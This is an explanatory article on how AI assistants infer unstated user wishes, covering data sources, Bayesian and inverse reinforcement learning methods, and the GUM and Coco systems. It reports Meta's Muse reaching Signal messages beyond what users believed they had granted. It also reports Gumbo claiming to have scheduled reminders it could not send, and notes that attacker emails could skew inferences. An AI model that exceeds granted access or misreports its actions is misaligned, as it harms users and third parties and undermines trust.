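# How Far an AI Assistant May Look Beyond Its User to Infer What the User Wants

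## The question and the kinds of evidence an assistant can use

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests and does tasks for the person using it. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Older chatbots reply when someone types a question. Newer *agents* can also read a mailbox, book a table or send a message, sometimes while the person is asleep. Because people seldom say everything they want, both kinds have to work out the rest.

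The request "suggest something for Saturday night" leaves out whether the person will be alone, how much they can spend, how far they will travel and whether they want to leave the house. Any reply relies on guesses about what the person wants. An assistant that lists the ten best-rated restaurants in town has guessed that this person wants dinner and has much the same taste as everybody else. Even an assistant that asks a question first has guessed which question matters. Google's case for personalization starts from a similar observation. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Venkatachary (2026) points out that people who search for "running shoes" usually want the brands and styles they already prefer rather than a list of bestsellers.

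So the assistant needs evidence from outside the sentence, and the question is how far it may look. It could check the person's calendar, messages from the friend who usually comes along, or that friend's public posts.

### Wishes, instructions and proxies

The *principal* is the person or body an assistant acts for. An *associate* is anyone connected with the principal (a relative, friend, colleague or correspondent) who has not engaged the assistant. The *instruction* is what the principal told the assistant to do. The *wish* is what the principal wants done or wants to happen, whether or not they have said it. The principal's *interest* is what would be good for them.

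A user's wording, wish and interest can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose a man types "book the steakhouse for Saturday". His wish may be for an evening that his visiting father will enjoy. If the steakhouse is full, another one across town would fit the wording but might not satisfy the wish. His interest, given what his doctor told him last month, may lie in ordering fish. An assistant that books a fish restaurant for his health without telling him is acting on its own view of his good rather than estimating what he wants, and that needs a separate justification.

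*Preference inference* means estimating what a person wants from evidence other than a direct statement. Because nobody can observe a wish directly, an assistant relies on a *proxy*, an observable fact that stands in for the wish, such as a purchase or a friend's taste.

Inferring what a user wants is different from retrieving a fact, although products often do both in one answer. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes standing in line at a tyre shop and asking Gemini, Google's assistant, for help with his family's minivan. Gemini retrieved the licence plate number from a photograph, and he could check that against the van itself. It also suggested an all-weather tyre, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. Here it used past trips as a proxy for what the family would want from its tyres in future, which is a sensible guess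 but not one that photographs can confirm.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of ChatGPT's memory, distinguishes instructions about how to respond ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal preferences or constraints ("I'm vegetarian") and implicit preferences, as when someone who lives near San Francisco would presumably like local suggestions. OpenAI tests separately whether the system recalls facts about the user and whether its answers respect the user's preferences. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives OpenAI's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026 and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Knowing something about a user and acting on it are evidently separate skills. OpenAI's example for the second test is a preference the user had stated (the vegetarian asks for meal ideas), so the 71.3%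 does not measure how often ChatGPT correctly guesses an unstated wish, which is probably harder.

Products nonetheless increasingly rely on what users have not stated. Users of earlier versions of Gemini could teach it key facts about themselves, whereas newer features personalize answers without any teaching, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Muse, the agent that Meta released in September 2026, can infer goals its user has never stated, according to a TIME investigation described in Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise*. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings.

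### Five circles of evidence

The evidence an assistant might use falls into five circles, each reaching further from the principal's words.

The innermost kind of evidence is the instruction itself. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a user who asks for restaurants and mentions living in Wicker Park, a neighbourhood of Chicago. The assistant can then suggest nearby places without searching the user's files. Even a request for "something for Saturday night" contains a little evidence, since it fixes a time and suggests that the user has not settled on dinner.

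The next circle is the conversation, where the principal might have complained ten minutes ago about an exhausting week. Sampson and Bogen explain that developers make such remarks available by sending earlier messages, or summaries of them, back to the model with the new request. Many products also keep details from old chats, such as names, locations and family members, for later sessions. Saved chats belong in this circle because the principal addressed them to the assistant, though possibly for a different purpose.

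The third circle holds the principal's own records: mail, calendar, photographs, purchases, searches and location history. The principal made these for other reasons, or a device made them automatically. Venkatachary gives the example of the request "Plan a list of restaurants for my upcoming trip that are near my hotel". Gemini searches recent email for the trip, then looks for past restaurant reservations, and can also use places the user has saved, photographs, old chats, search queries and YouTube history. The hotel booking establishes where the user is staying, but the rest is proxy evidence. A past reservation shows where the user went, though someone else may have chosen the place, and a saved restaurant shows only that the user once thought of going there.

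The fourth circle is information about the user's associates. In Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, a woman called Layla asks her assistant to book the tapas restaurant she read about last week, invite everyone in her book club, and let her know if the journey would take anyone more than an hour. The assistant can find the restaurant in her browsing history, but the journey times depend on where each member will set out from, so it cannot finish this ordinary errand without information about people who never asked for its help.

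The outermost kind of evidence is public and population data, such as opening hours, ratings, the weather forecast and what people in general do on a Saturday. It also includes patterns across many users. Sampson and Bogen describe *user modeling*, in which a system maps similarities and differences between users and compresses them into a long string of numbers. The system can then suggest what people with similar histories went on to choose. Even the developers may find it hard to tell which characteristics those numbers represent.

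Wider evidence is not always more intrusive. An assistant may consult a weather forecast, which concerns nobody in particular, more freely than the principal's own medical letters. But a named friend's public post is information about an associate, even though anyone can read it.

The third and fourth circles are the hardest to keep apart because they share the same storage. An inbox is mostly what other people wrote. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, points out in KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story, that an agent that reads someone's mail also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it. Photo libraries also include other people. Before Gemini can personalize from Google Photos, users must turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, and select which face is their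 own, so the remaining groups show other people. Meta tells non-users in a help-centre notice, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *Meta Muse crea schede su amici e colleghi, anche senza consenso*, that if a Muse user asks what meetings they have that week, the names of the other participants and the details of the events may enter both the request and the answer.

Users grant access app by app, and every app holds information about more than one person, so in practice a user who consents to the third circle also gives the assistant much of the fourth.

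### What assistants can reach now

Google launched Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026, as a test version for paying subscribers in the United States. It lets Gemini reason across a user's Google accounts. The user chooses which apps to connect, and all connections are off by default. As of March 2026 Google listed four: Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Photos, YouTube history, and saved data from services such as Search, Maps and Shopping. Google said the benefits included insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world". Disconnecting an app does not stop Gemini from using public information from services such as Search and YouTube.

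The model does not necessarily read everything it can access. Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and Venkatachary notes that a user's mail and photos often exceed that many times over. A retrieval step, which Google calls "context packing", therefore selects what looks relevant. An inference can go wrong because the selection left out the message that would have corrected it.

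Associates have a little control over what Gemini can open. It can read Drive files that others have shared with the user, but Google says it cannot do so if the file's owner has disabled downloading, copying and printing. It also cannot open an inbox that another person has delegated to the user.

Gemini Spark, Google's agent, has wider access. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists connected apps, past chats, Personal Intelligence, location and websites where the user is signed in as sources Spark can use. When Spark works through the user's own Chrome browser, it can access every site the user can, and with permission it can use saved passwords. Spark asks for confirmation before it browses the web for a task, sends a message, changes data, makes a purchase or submits a form. Google's examples of steps that need confirmation do not include reading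 a connected mailbox. As of August 2026, Google did not offer Spark in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* dates the launch of Meta's Muse to 8 September 2026, and by October Muse had more than 10 million downloads. It can use a browser, connected accounts and, on some devices, far more. Meta says that Muse learns from public information and from what the user chooses to share. Muse also organizes what it learns by person. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, drawing on a WIRED report, describes an hourly routine in Muse's internal instructions that can create a page for each person around the user, including relatives, colleagues and people the user only follows online.

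OpenAI followed in late September with dots, "always on" helpers that run on their own cloud computers and can work inside ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. ChatGPT can also connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. OpenAI says that if the user has memory switched on, eligible information from those accounts may also help personalize ChatGPT, so a message fetched for one task could shape the answer to another. Shivam's November 2026 overview, *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, also includes Apple's revised Siri, Samsung's Bixby, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It lists emails, messages, contacts, documents, calendars and browsing activity as data such agents may need.

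### Reliability and entitlement

Every use of this evidence raises the question of whether the inference is reliable and the separate question of whether the assistant is entitled to the information.

Venkatachary gives a case where only reliability fails. A user connects Gmail to Gemini, which finds a receipt for heavy-metal concert tickets and starts suggesting similar concerts nearby. The user had bought the tickets as a birthday present for a brother, so the receipt, though genuine, was evidence of the brother's taste. The user had already given Gemini permission to read it, so more consent would not have helped. Google lists this mistake among several known errors of the same kind.

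The opposite failure appears in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters story about internal posts at Meta. Muse reminded one employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. This was a reasonable guess about her wishes, and in her post, as Reuters quotes it, she did not complain that the reminder was mistaken. She objected that she had "definitely" not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague answered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta says Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Reuters, working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone through its notifications, and on an Apple laptop through accessibility and screenshot tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.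 Apple has since restricted developers' use of the accessibility tools on Macs and added a separate set of permissions for agents, which largely prevents Muse from reading messages this way on a laptop.

Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether an assistant had no right to its information or the information was unreliable. Another Meta employee, whose Muse normally sent him tides and weather for fishing, received two bank balances, although he had never discussed banking with it. The balances may have been a stranger's, in which case Muse had no right to them, or Muse may have made them up, which would make them worthless as evidence. Meta said the model had made up many such messages, but Reuters could not establish which explanation was true.

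The questions also conflict, because information from a wider circle can improve a guess. In Infobae's *Muse, la IA de Meta, usa los datos de los usuarios* (2026), Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts argues that an agent needs context about the people around its user to be useful, and gives the example of remembering which flowers the user's partner prefers. The example is fair, because pleasing a partner depends on the partner's taste, which the user's own shopping history may not show. But the argument is only about usefulness, and the partner may never have agreed to let Muse keep this information. Infobae notes that only the person who installed Muse can delete what it has stored.

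## How a system infers wishes from behaviour and surroundings

If nobody has told an assistant which flowers a user's partner prefers, it has to infer the preference from evidence of what somebody did, such as three florist's receipts for tulips.

Researchers had a formal account of how to infer wishes from behaviour well before AI assistants could read a user's email. It comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to act so that it collects as much of a numerical score, called a reward, as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program watches somebody else act and estimates which reward would explain the behaviour. This reward represents the person's wishes by giving each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats the task as a case of an older statistical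 problem, finding out what a decision maker prefers and by how much, and gives it a Bayesian form.

### From behaviour back to a wish

Bayesian preference inference starts from a list of candidate wishes. Suppose an assistant considers two candidates, that its user wants a quiet weekend or a lively one. Each candidate gets a *prior*, the probability the assistant assigns to it before looking at evidence about this weekend. If the user went out on seven of the last ten weekends, a reasonable prior is 70% for lively and 30% for quiet.

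The assistant also needs a model of how each wish would show in what the user does. Someone who wants quiet will probably cook at home on Friday, though they might still go to a concert because a friend had a spare ticket. The model turns such expectations into probabilities, and Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

P(wish | behaviour) = P(behaviour | wish) × P(wish) ÷ P(behaviour)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the wish after the assistant has taken the behaviour into account. The divisor is the same for every candidate wish and only makes the posteriors add up to 100%.

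Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis apply this to someone who acts over many steps. There are far more candidate wishes than a computer could check one by one, so their program samples them. It draws a reward function from the prior, works out how a person with that reward would behave, and computes how probable the observed actions would then have been. A new draw replaces the current one whenever it explains the actions better, and only some of the time when it explains them worse. Over many rounds, the program spends most of its time on the rewards with the highest posterior probability. Because the program is given the actions, it can ignore the environment's chance responses to them, which cancel out of the formula.

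### A rule for imperfect choices

People do not always pick what suits them best, so the model of behaviour has to allow for slips. The usual model is the *noisily rational* choice rule, which the technical literature calls Boltzmann-rational:

P(choice | wish) = exp(β × value of that choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here exp is the exponential function, the value measures how well an option serves the wish, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The table applies the rule to the weekend example, with invented values and β = 1.

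| Friday evening | Value if the user wants quiet | Value if the user wants a lively time | Chance of this choice if quiet | Chance of this choice if lively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook at home | 3 | 0 | 70.5% | 4.2% |
| Corner café | 2 | 1 | 25.9% | 11.4% |
| Concert | 0 | 3 | 3.5% | 84.4% |

If the user cooks at home, the probability of "quiet" rises from 30% to 88%. If they go to the concert, it falls to 2%. Going to the café is weaker evidence. It suits a quiet weekend better than a lively one, but "lively" was more probable to begin with, so the probability of "quiet" rises only to 49%.

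These results depend heavily on β. With β = 3, the same trip to the café raises the probability of "quiet" to 89%, because a person who acts this consistently would hardly ever choose a café over a concert if they wanted a lively weekend. With β = 0, the person chooses at random under either wish, so the probability stays at 30%. An assistant that overestimates how consistently its user acts on their wishes will therefore infer too much from small choices.

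Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from the modest assumption that people settle for good-enough options, which on average fall short of the best available one by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, they take the one that builds in no further information, which statisticians call the maximum-entropy distribution. This is the rule above, with a smaller β for a larger shortfall. The rule is therefore a sensible default when nothing else is known about a person's errors, but the derivation does not establish that people err in this way. Someone who makes the same mistake every week, for example, would not fit the rule.

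A system can also estimate β together with the reward, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do by giving β its own prior. In their experiments, the method recovered an agent's preferences accurately even when the agent had acted on them poorly, and it then found better ways to satisfy them. For an assistant, this is the main advantage of inferring a wish over copying behaviour. If a user keeps missing flights because they book a train that reaches the airport too late, an assistant that copies past bookings will book the same train, whereas one that has inferred the wish to arrive on time can suggest an earlier one.

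### Corrections, instructions and silence

Jeon and colleagues proposed treating much of what people do around a machine as a choice, even when it doesn't look like one. On their account, a person who corrects a robot, instructs it or switches it off has picked one option from a set, even if nobody wrote the set down. To learn from that choice, the robot needs the set of options and a way to translate each one into something the robot would do. They call this translation *grounding*, and it is necessary because a shove or a sentence has value only through its effect on the robot's behaviour.

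A system can infer what a person wants from a correction. Suppose a person pushes a moving robot arm away from the edge of a table. Each push the person could have made corresponds to a smoothly bent version of the robot's planned path. The robot learns that the person prefers the path they chose to the other bent paths, and it can apply that preference to later movements. An assistant gets similar evidence when a user deletes the last line of a draft email before sending it.

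Instructions work the same way, as choices among the things the person could have said. "Do not go into the water" implies that the robot should go somewhere and stay dry on the way. A robot that never moved would also obey the instruction, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and Jeon and colleagues show that their formula for instructions is equivalent to a standard model of it. Praise and blame also need some interpretation. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments which found that people reward or punish a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so a scolding is evidence that the person expected something better.

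A robot can infer what a person nearby wants even from their inaction, if they can turn it off while it carries out its plan. Turning it off means they prefer that it stop where it is rather than finish the plan, and doing nothing means the reverse. Every moment without an intervention therefore counts as mild approval.

How much an assistant can infer from a user's silence depends on whether the user was really choosing. Suppose an assistant announces a plan worth 1 to its user if the plan is right and −1 if it is wrong, while stopping the plan is worth 0. With β = 1, a user who reads the announcement lets a good plan run 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time. Starting from even odds, silence raises the probability that the plan is good to 73%. If the user reads only one announcement in five, silence follows good plans 95% of the time and bad ones 85% of the time, so the probability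 rises only to 53%. Jeon and colleagues warn that because nobody observes an implied set of options, a robot may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong reward from it. An assistant would make this mistake if it sent notices to a sleeping user and treated the silence as a choice.

The kind of feedback a person chooses is also evidence of what they want. If someone switches a robot off instead of nudging it or explaining what was wrong, that suggests stopping it mattered more to them. A robot can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces are independent of one another for any given wish. Personal records often don't meet this condition. Ten emails about one work trip to Cleveland are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and a system that multiplied them all would greatly overestimate the probability that its user likes Cleveland.

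### The intact vase

Jeon and colleagues include shoes lined up at a front door among the evidence that people leave unintentionally. Somebody took the trouble to arrange them, so a robot that has never met the household can still learn a little about what its members want. The idea comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which remains the clearest example of inferring wishes from objects rather than words.

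Their example is a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. A robot that follows only the instruction would walk into the vase and break it. But Alice has been moving around this room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she did not care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can conclude that she does care and walk around it. Wishes like this are the ones people most often leave unsaid, because they are already satisfied and nothing brings them to mind.

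To make this precise, Shah and colleagues describe the room by a handful of features, such as the number of broken vases and whether someone is standing on a carpet. A wish is a set of weights on those features. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, then looks for the weights that would make the present state of the room most probable:

P(state now | wish) = the sum of P(past | wish) over every past that ends in that state

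The algorithm starts with provisional weights. It uses the noisily rational rule to work out how Alice would have behaved under those weights, and considers every sequence of steps that could have left the room as the robot finds it. It gives more influence to the more likely sequences, adjusts the weights to make those sequences more probable, and repeats the process. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the reward for following the instruction, using an adjustable number to set the balance between them.

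The environment's behaviour cancelled out of the calculation for Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, but it does not here because the robot never sees Alice act. The robot has to know how its world works, including whether vases break when someone walks into them, to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened without her.

Shah and colleagues compared a robot using the method with three others in small grid worlds. The first of these followed only its instruction, the second avoided any change to the room's features, and the third avoided actions that would put parts of the world out of reach. In the room with the vase, only the first broke the vase. In a test with a moving toy train, the robot that avoided change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot using the method, which simulated the past, left the train running because its position at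 any moment did not help explain the state of the room.

The method could also infer tasks. In one world, the robot had no instruction but found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. It inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and went on harvesting, while the more cautious robots did not harvest at all. In another world, the train would stop unless someone gave it a fresh battery. The robot knew that there had been two batteries and found only one, with the train still running, so it inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and delivered the remaining battery on its way to the door. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because someone who uses up a battery behaves almost the same way as someone who wants to be rid of it. This is an example of the general problem that different wishes can fit the same behaviour.

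In the last test, the vase stood on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting corner and her goal. When the robot was given Alice's starting position, it could infer nothing from the intact vase, because she would have left it alone whether or not she cared about it. The robot broke the vase on its way to the door. When Shah and colleagues instead made every starting point equally likely, the robot considered pasts in which Alice had started at the purple door and would have had to step around the vase, so it left the vase intact. It behaved better with less information about the past, but only because it inferred that Alice had taken care around the vase, which she had never needed to do.

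The same limit applies to digital records. An assistant can learn something about what a user wants from a charity's newsletter that has sat in their inbox for two years if the user regularly clears out old mail, but almost nothing if the user never scrolls that far.

The inference also depends on the time horizon, which is how long the robot assumes Alice was acting before it arrived. If it assumes she took only one or two steps, almost any wish could explain them, so the robot stays uncertain. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But it gets worse at inferring tasks, because it concludes that someone who collected only two apples in a hundred steps didn't want apples very much. In these tests, a robot with the wrong horizon did at worst about as well as one that simply followed the instruction, but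 Shah and colleagues caution that this robustness may be specific to grid worlds.

The researchers present the work as a proof of concept. Their method relied on hand-picked features, known physics and worlds small enough to list every state. It also attributes the present state to human effort, so it would miss people's wish for oxygen in the air, which the atmosphere satisfies despite what they do. The researchers also doubt that a robot should act on a task it has inferred, since it might do that task instead of the one Alice gave it. They suggest that it could tell her about the conflict and ask her what to do.

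A shared home is a harder case because the vase may belong to someone else. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a room as the work of several people who pursue different tasks but share constraints, such as not breaking things. This could help a robot decide what to leave alone, but it would not identify whose wish the vase represents.

A year later, Jeon and colleagues added the method to their own framework. They treat the present state as a choice from all the states the room could have been in, so a spotless carpet next to a worn path counts as a decision to keep off the carpet. Their version averages over the possible pasts, while the original adds up the probabilities of those pasts, so the two methods are similar but can give different numbers.

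### General User Models

None of these methods could be applied directly to an inbox, because someone first has to list the features and the candidate wishes. A large language model can write the candidate wishes itself. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on that ability, the General User Model (GUM), which turns whatever appears on a person's computer into short statements about that person.

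GUM starts with *observations*, such as screenshots, notifications and emails. One language model describes each screenshot in words, and another turns the descriptions into *propositions*, which are statements about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record with confidence 1.0 that the user has been invited to the wedding. It might also guess, with confidence 0.4, that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. GUM stores the supporting observations and a short explanation with each proposition, so the user can see where it came from.

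GUM then compares each new proposition with earlier ones. It retrieves those with similar wording, favouring recent ones and avoiding near-duplicates. A language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition, then rewrites the related propositions using all the evidence and gives them new confidences. In one example, GUM had recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, GUM changed the proposition to state that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raised its confidence to 10 out of 10. Contrary evidence can lower a proposition's confidence to zero, in which case it stays stored but no longer appears in ordinary searches.

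As Shaikh and colleagues say, this is loosely Bayesian. The old confidence serves as a prior and the revised one as a posterior, but GUM contains no explicit model of how a wish would produce behaviour. The language model just gives a confidence number when prompted, so whether such numbers mean anything needs to be tested.

A privacy filter called Audit runs before GUM forms any propositions. It draws on contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For each observation, the filter retrieves GUM's existing information about the user's habits. It then prompts the model to determine whether the user is disclosing anything new, what kind of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it and whether it should go through. If a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types in a banking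 password, the filter should block the observation. Audit identifies whose information it is handling but judges by the user's sharing habits, so the preferences of a friend whose messages appear on the screen don't affect the decision.

#### How accurate the propositions were

In the first study, 18 people each ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting propositions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate. Accuracy was similar without retrieval (73%) and without both retrieval and revision (74%), though participants preferred the full system's propositions in direct comparisons.

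The full system's main advantage was in the confidence it gave each proposition, which Shaikh and colleagues measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth, counted as 1 for a correct proposition and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a system that always gave 50% would score 0.25. GUM scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without retrieval. Every proposition with the highest confidence was correct, and most of the error came from propositions that were true more often than their stated confidence. Even so, GUM's overall score was only slightly better than the roughly 0.18 that a system would have scored by giving every proposition 76%.

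The accuracy figure should also be read with care, because many of the propositions were about facts or traits rather than wishes, and some would be true of almost anyone. One proposition counted as correct, for example, was that the participant valued privacy and was interested in how others used their personal information. The comparison versions all used the participant's own mail, so the study cannot show how many propositions a stranger would have found just as accurate about themselves.

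The second study used an assistant called Gumbo, which builds a GUM from screenshots and offers help without being asked. Five people who knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance ran it for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than a system that answers 50% to everything. Shaikh and colleagues call the propositions calibrated and note that the error again came from underconfidence, which they consider safer than overconfidence. That preference is reasonable for an assistant that might otherwise presume too much, but these results don't justify reading a confidence of 0.4 as a 40% chance.

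Gumbo's suggestions show more clearly how useful the propositions are. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one person who was about to move house, Gumbo identified the roommate, the budget and the move-in deadline, and drew up a schedule, although half the conversation with the roommate was not in English. GUM had recorded that another person enjoyed planning travel, so Gumbo treated the planning as part of what that person wanted. It offered ideas for a honeymoon and left the planning to them. Some suggestions came too late, and about a fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. In one case, it claimed to have scheduled reminders that it could not send.

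Despite the filter, participants in the email study flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions as violations of their privacy. One participant, who flagged two of them, had not expected the system to name friends. Another, who flagged three, found that GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. This was a failure of reliability as well as privacy. Strangers can send email to a user's inbox, and Shaikh and colleagues point out that an attacker could write messages designed to change what the system infers about its user. In the screen study, one participant objected that the filter had inferred permission to store sensitive topics from the fact that the participant had discussed them with other people, which is poor evidence that someone wants software to store them.

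### Deep Personalization

Another weakness of GUM, as *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that the user never confirms its propositions. The paper's system, Coco, uses GUM as its long-term memory and adds feedback. An "Observer Agent" watches the desktop, describes what is happening, infers what the user is trying to do and decides whether to offer help. Coco counts an offer as right if the user accepts it; otherwise, if the user rejects it, Coco counts it as wrong and rewrites its record of that moment. It also looks back over past activity for missed opportunities, such as times when the user got stuck or later opened a chatbot for the same job. Coco learns from these cases by revising its written instructions or adjusting a small set of the model's internal parameters.

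Coco's rules on inferring preferences from silence are stricter than the off-switch analysis would suggest. The prompt for finding missed opportunities forbids the model from ever inferring a preference "merely from silence". Another prompt forbids treating what appears on the screen as proof of a lasting preference. These rules discard some information, but the calculation about unread announcements suggests the loss is small when people often fail to notice what an assistant is doing.

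Shao and colleagues first tested Coco on a benchmark made from recordings of computer tasks. They used four invented personas, ranging from a user who likes to hand work over to one who wants help mainly when stuck. A language model took the role of each persona and judged whether help would be welcome at a given moment. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of welcome moments at which the system offered help with the share of its offers that were welcome. Three models scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation, and the best adapted version of each scored between 0.35 and 0.48.

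Part of that gain came from offering help more often. For the model with the highest score, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. The benchmark's label counts imply that a system that offered help at every moment would reach an average F1 of about 0.44. But such a system would be right only a third of the time, while the best adapted model was right 78% of the time, up from 65%, so Coco did more than make offers more frequent. The gain also varied by persona. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for the persona that usually wanted help, but stayed at 0.39 for the one that wanted it mainly when stuck.

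Ten people then used Coco in their everyday work for a week. Its approximate F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515, and all six participants who had received no useful suggestion on the first day later got some. Shao and colleagues counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked for help while Coco was silent, so they probably undercounted missed opportunities. The study had no comparison group using a version that never adapted, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from Coco's learning and how much from users getting used to it.

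Over a week of use by one of the researchers, Coco learned when to offer help. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and kept quiet when they were only scrolling past one. By the seventh, it also kept quiet while they worked checked material into a document, which they preferred to do alone. Both of Coco's main tests measured only this kind of wish, about when to receive help, and neither checked whether the propositions in its memory were true.

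The Observer Agent can run entirely on the user's own machine, so the screenshots can stay there. The part of Coco that carries out tasks still benefits from larger models in the cloud, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it may send those models context from memory. That context can include other people's names. Coco prompts the model to preserve these names because they make later retrieval easier.

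## Why the same behaviour fits different wishes

Even a complete record of what a person does would not be enough to determine what that person wants. A longer record would still correct some of the mistakes made by GUM and Coco, which learned from a few days of screenshots or a few hundred emails.

A man who nearly always orders dessert when he eats out may enjoy it. He may wish he could stop, but give in whenever the menu arrives. Or he may not care for dessert, and order it so that his friends don't feel awkward about ordering theirs. An assistant with access to every restaurant bill could predict his next order equally well whichever explanation is true. Which one is true matters once the assistant acts for him, such as by booking a table at a restaurant famous for its desserts.

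### Wishes and ways of pursuing them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in general form. They describe a person by a pair. One half is the person's reward function. The other is a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward into actions, including the person's skill, forgetfulness, bad habits and biases. An observer sees only what the two produce together:

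behaviour = planner(reward)

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Every possible reward function still fits the person's behaviour, because for any reward there is some planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour. To prove this, it is enough to describe a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

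Opposite wishes can explain the same behaviour equally well if the planner is reversed too. Under the noisily rational choice rule, if dessert is worth 2 to the man, going without is worth 0, and β is 1, he orders dessert 88% of the time. If dessert is instead worth −2 and β is −1, so that he tends to pick the worse option, the minus signs cancel and he still orders it 88% of the time. Hardly anyone tends to pick the worse option in everything they do, but weak will is a tendency to do so in one kind of choice.

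Under Bayes' rule, a person's behaviour changes the relative probability of two explanations only if they give that behaviour different probabilities. Suppose an assistant is trying to infer why a man orders dessert, and starts with probabilities of 60% for enjoyment, 25% for weak will and 15% for politeness. If each explanation makes dessert 88% likely when he eats with friends, a thousand such dinners leave those probabilities unchanged. Then he eats alone, where politeness makes dessert only 10% likely and the other two explanations still make it 88% likely. The probability of politeness rises to 57% if he skips dessert and falls to 2% if he orders it. Either way, enjoyment remains 2.4 times as probable as weak will.

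An assistant with this kind of uncertainty can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, the gap between what a course of action achieves and the best that was possible. If an assistant has no idea which reward is the true one, then whatever it does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

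### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the man wants nothing and just behaves this way. In the second, he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, so he never makes a mistake. In the third, he wants to avoid exactly what he does and fails every time. Each requires little more information than a description of his behaviour, and every other explanation needs at least that much to reproduce it.

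Preferring the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the person's wishes and the way they act on them adds only a couple of minus signs to the program. This part of the argument is hard to escape, although it depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but they would have to know the right answer first.

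Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. A full account of a person would need to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

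### What remains open under the right model

An assistant can avoid the problem by assuming a planner, as it does with the noisily rational rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what then remains undetermined even with unlimited data. They studied three standard models: perfect choice, noisily rational choice and a close variant of the latter.

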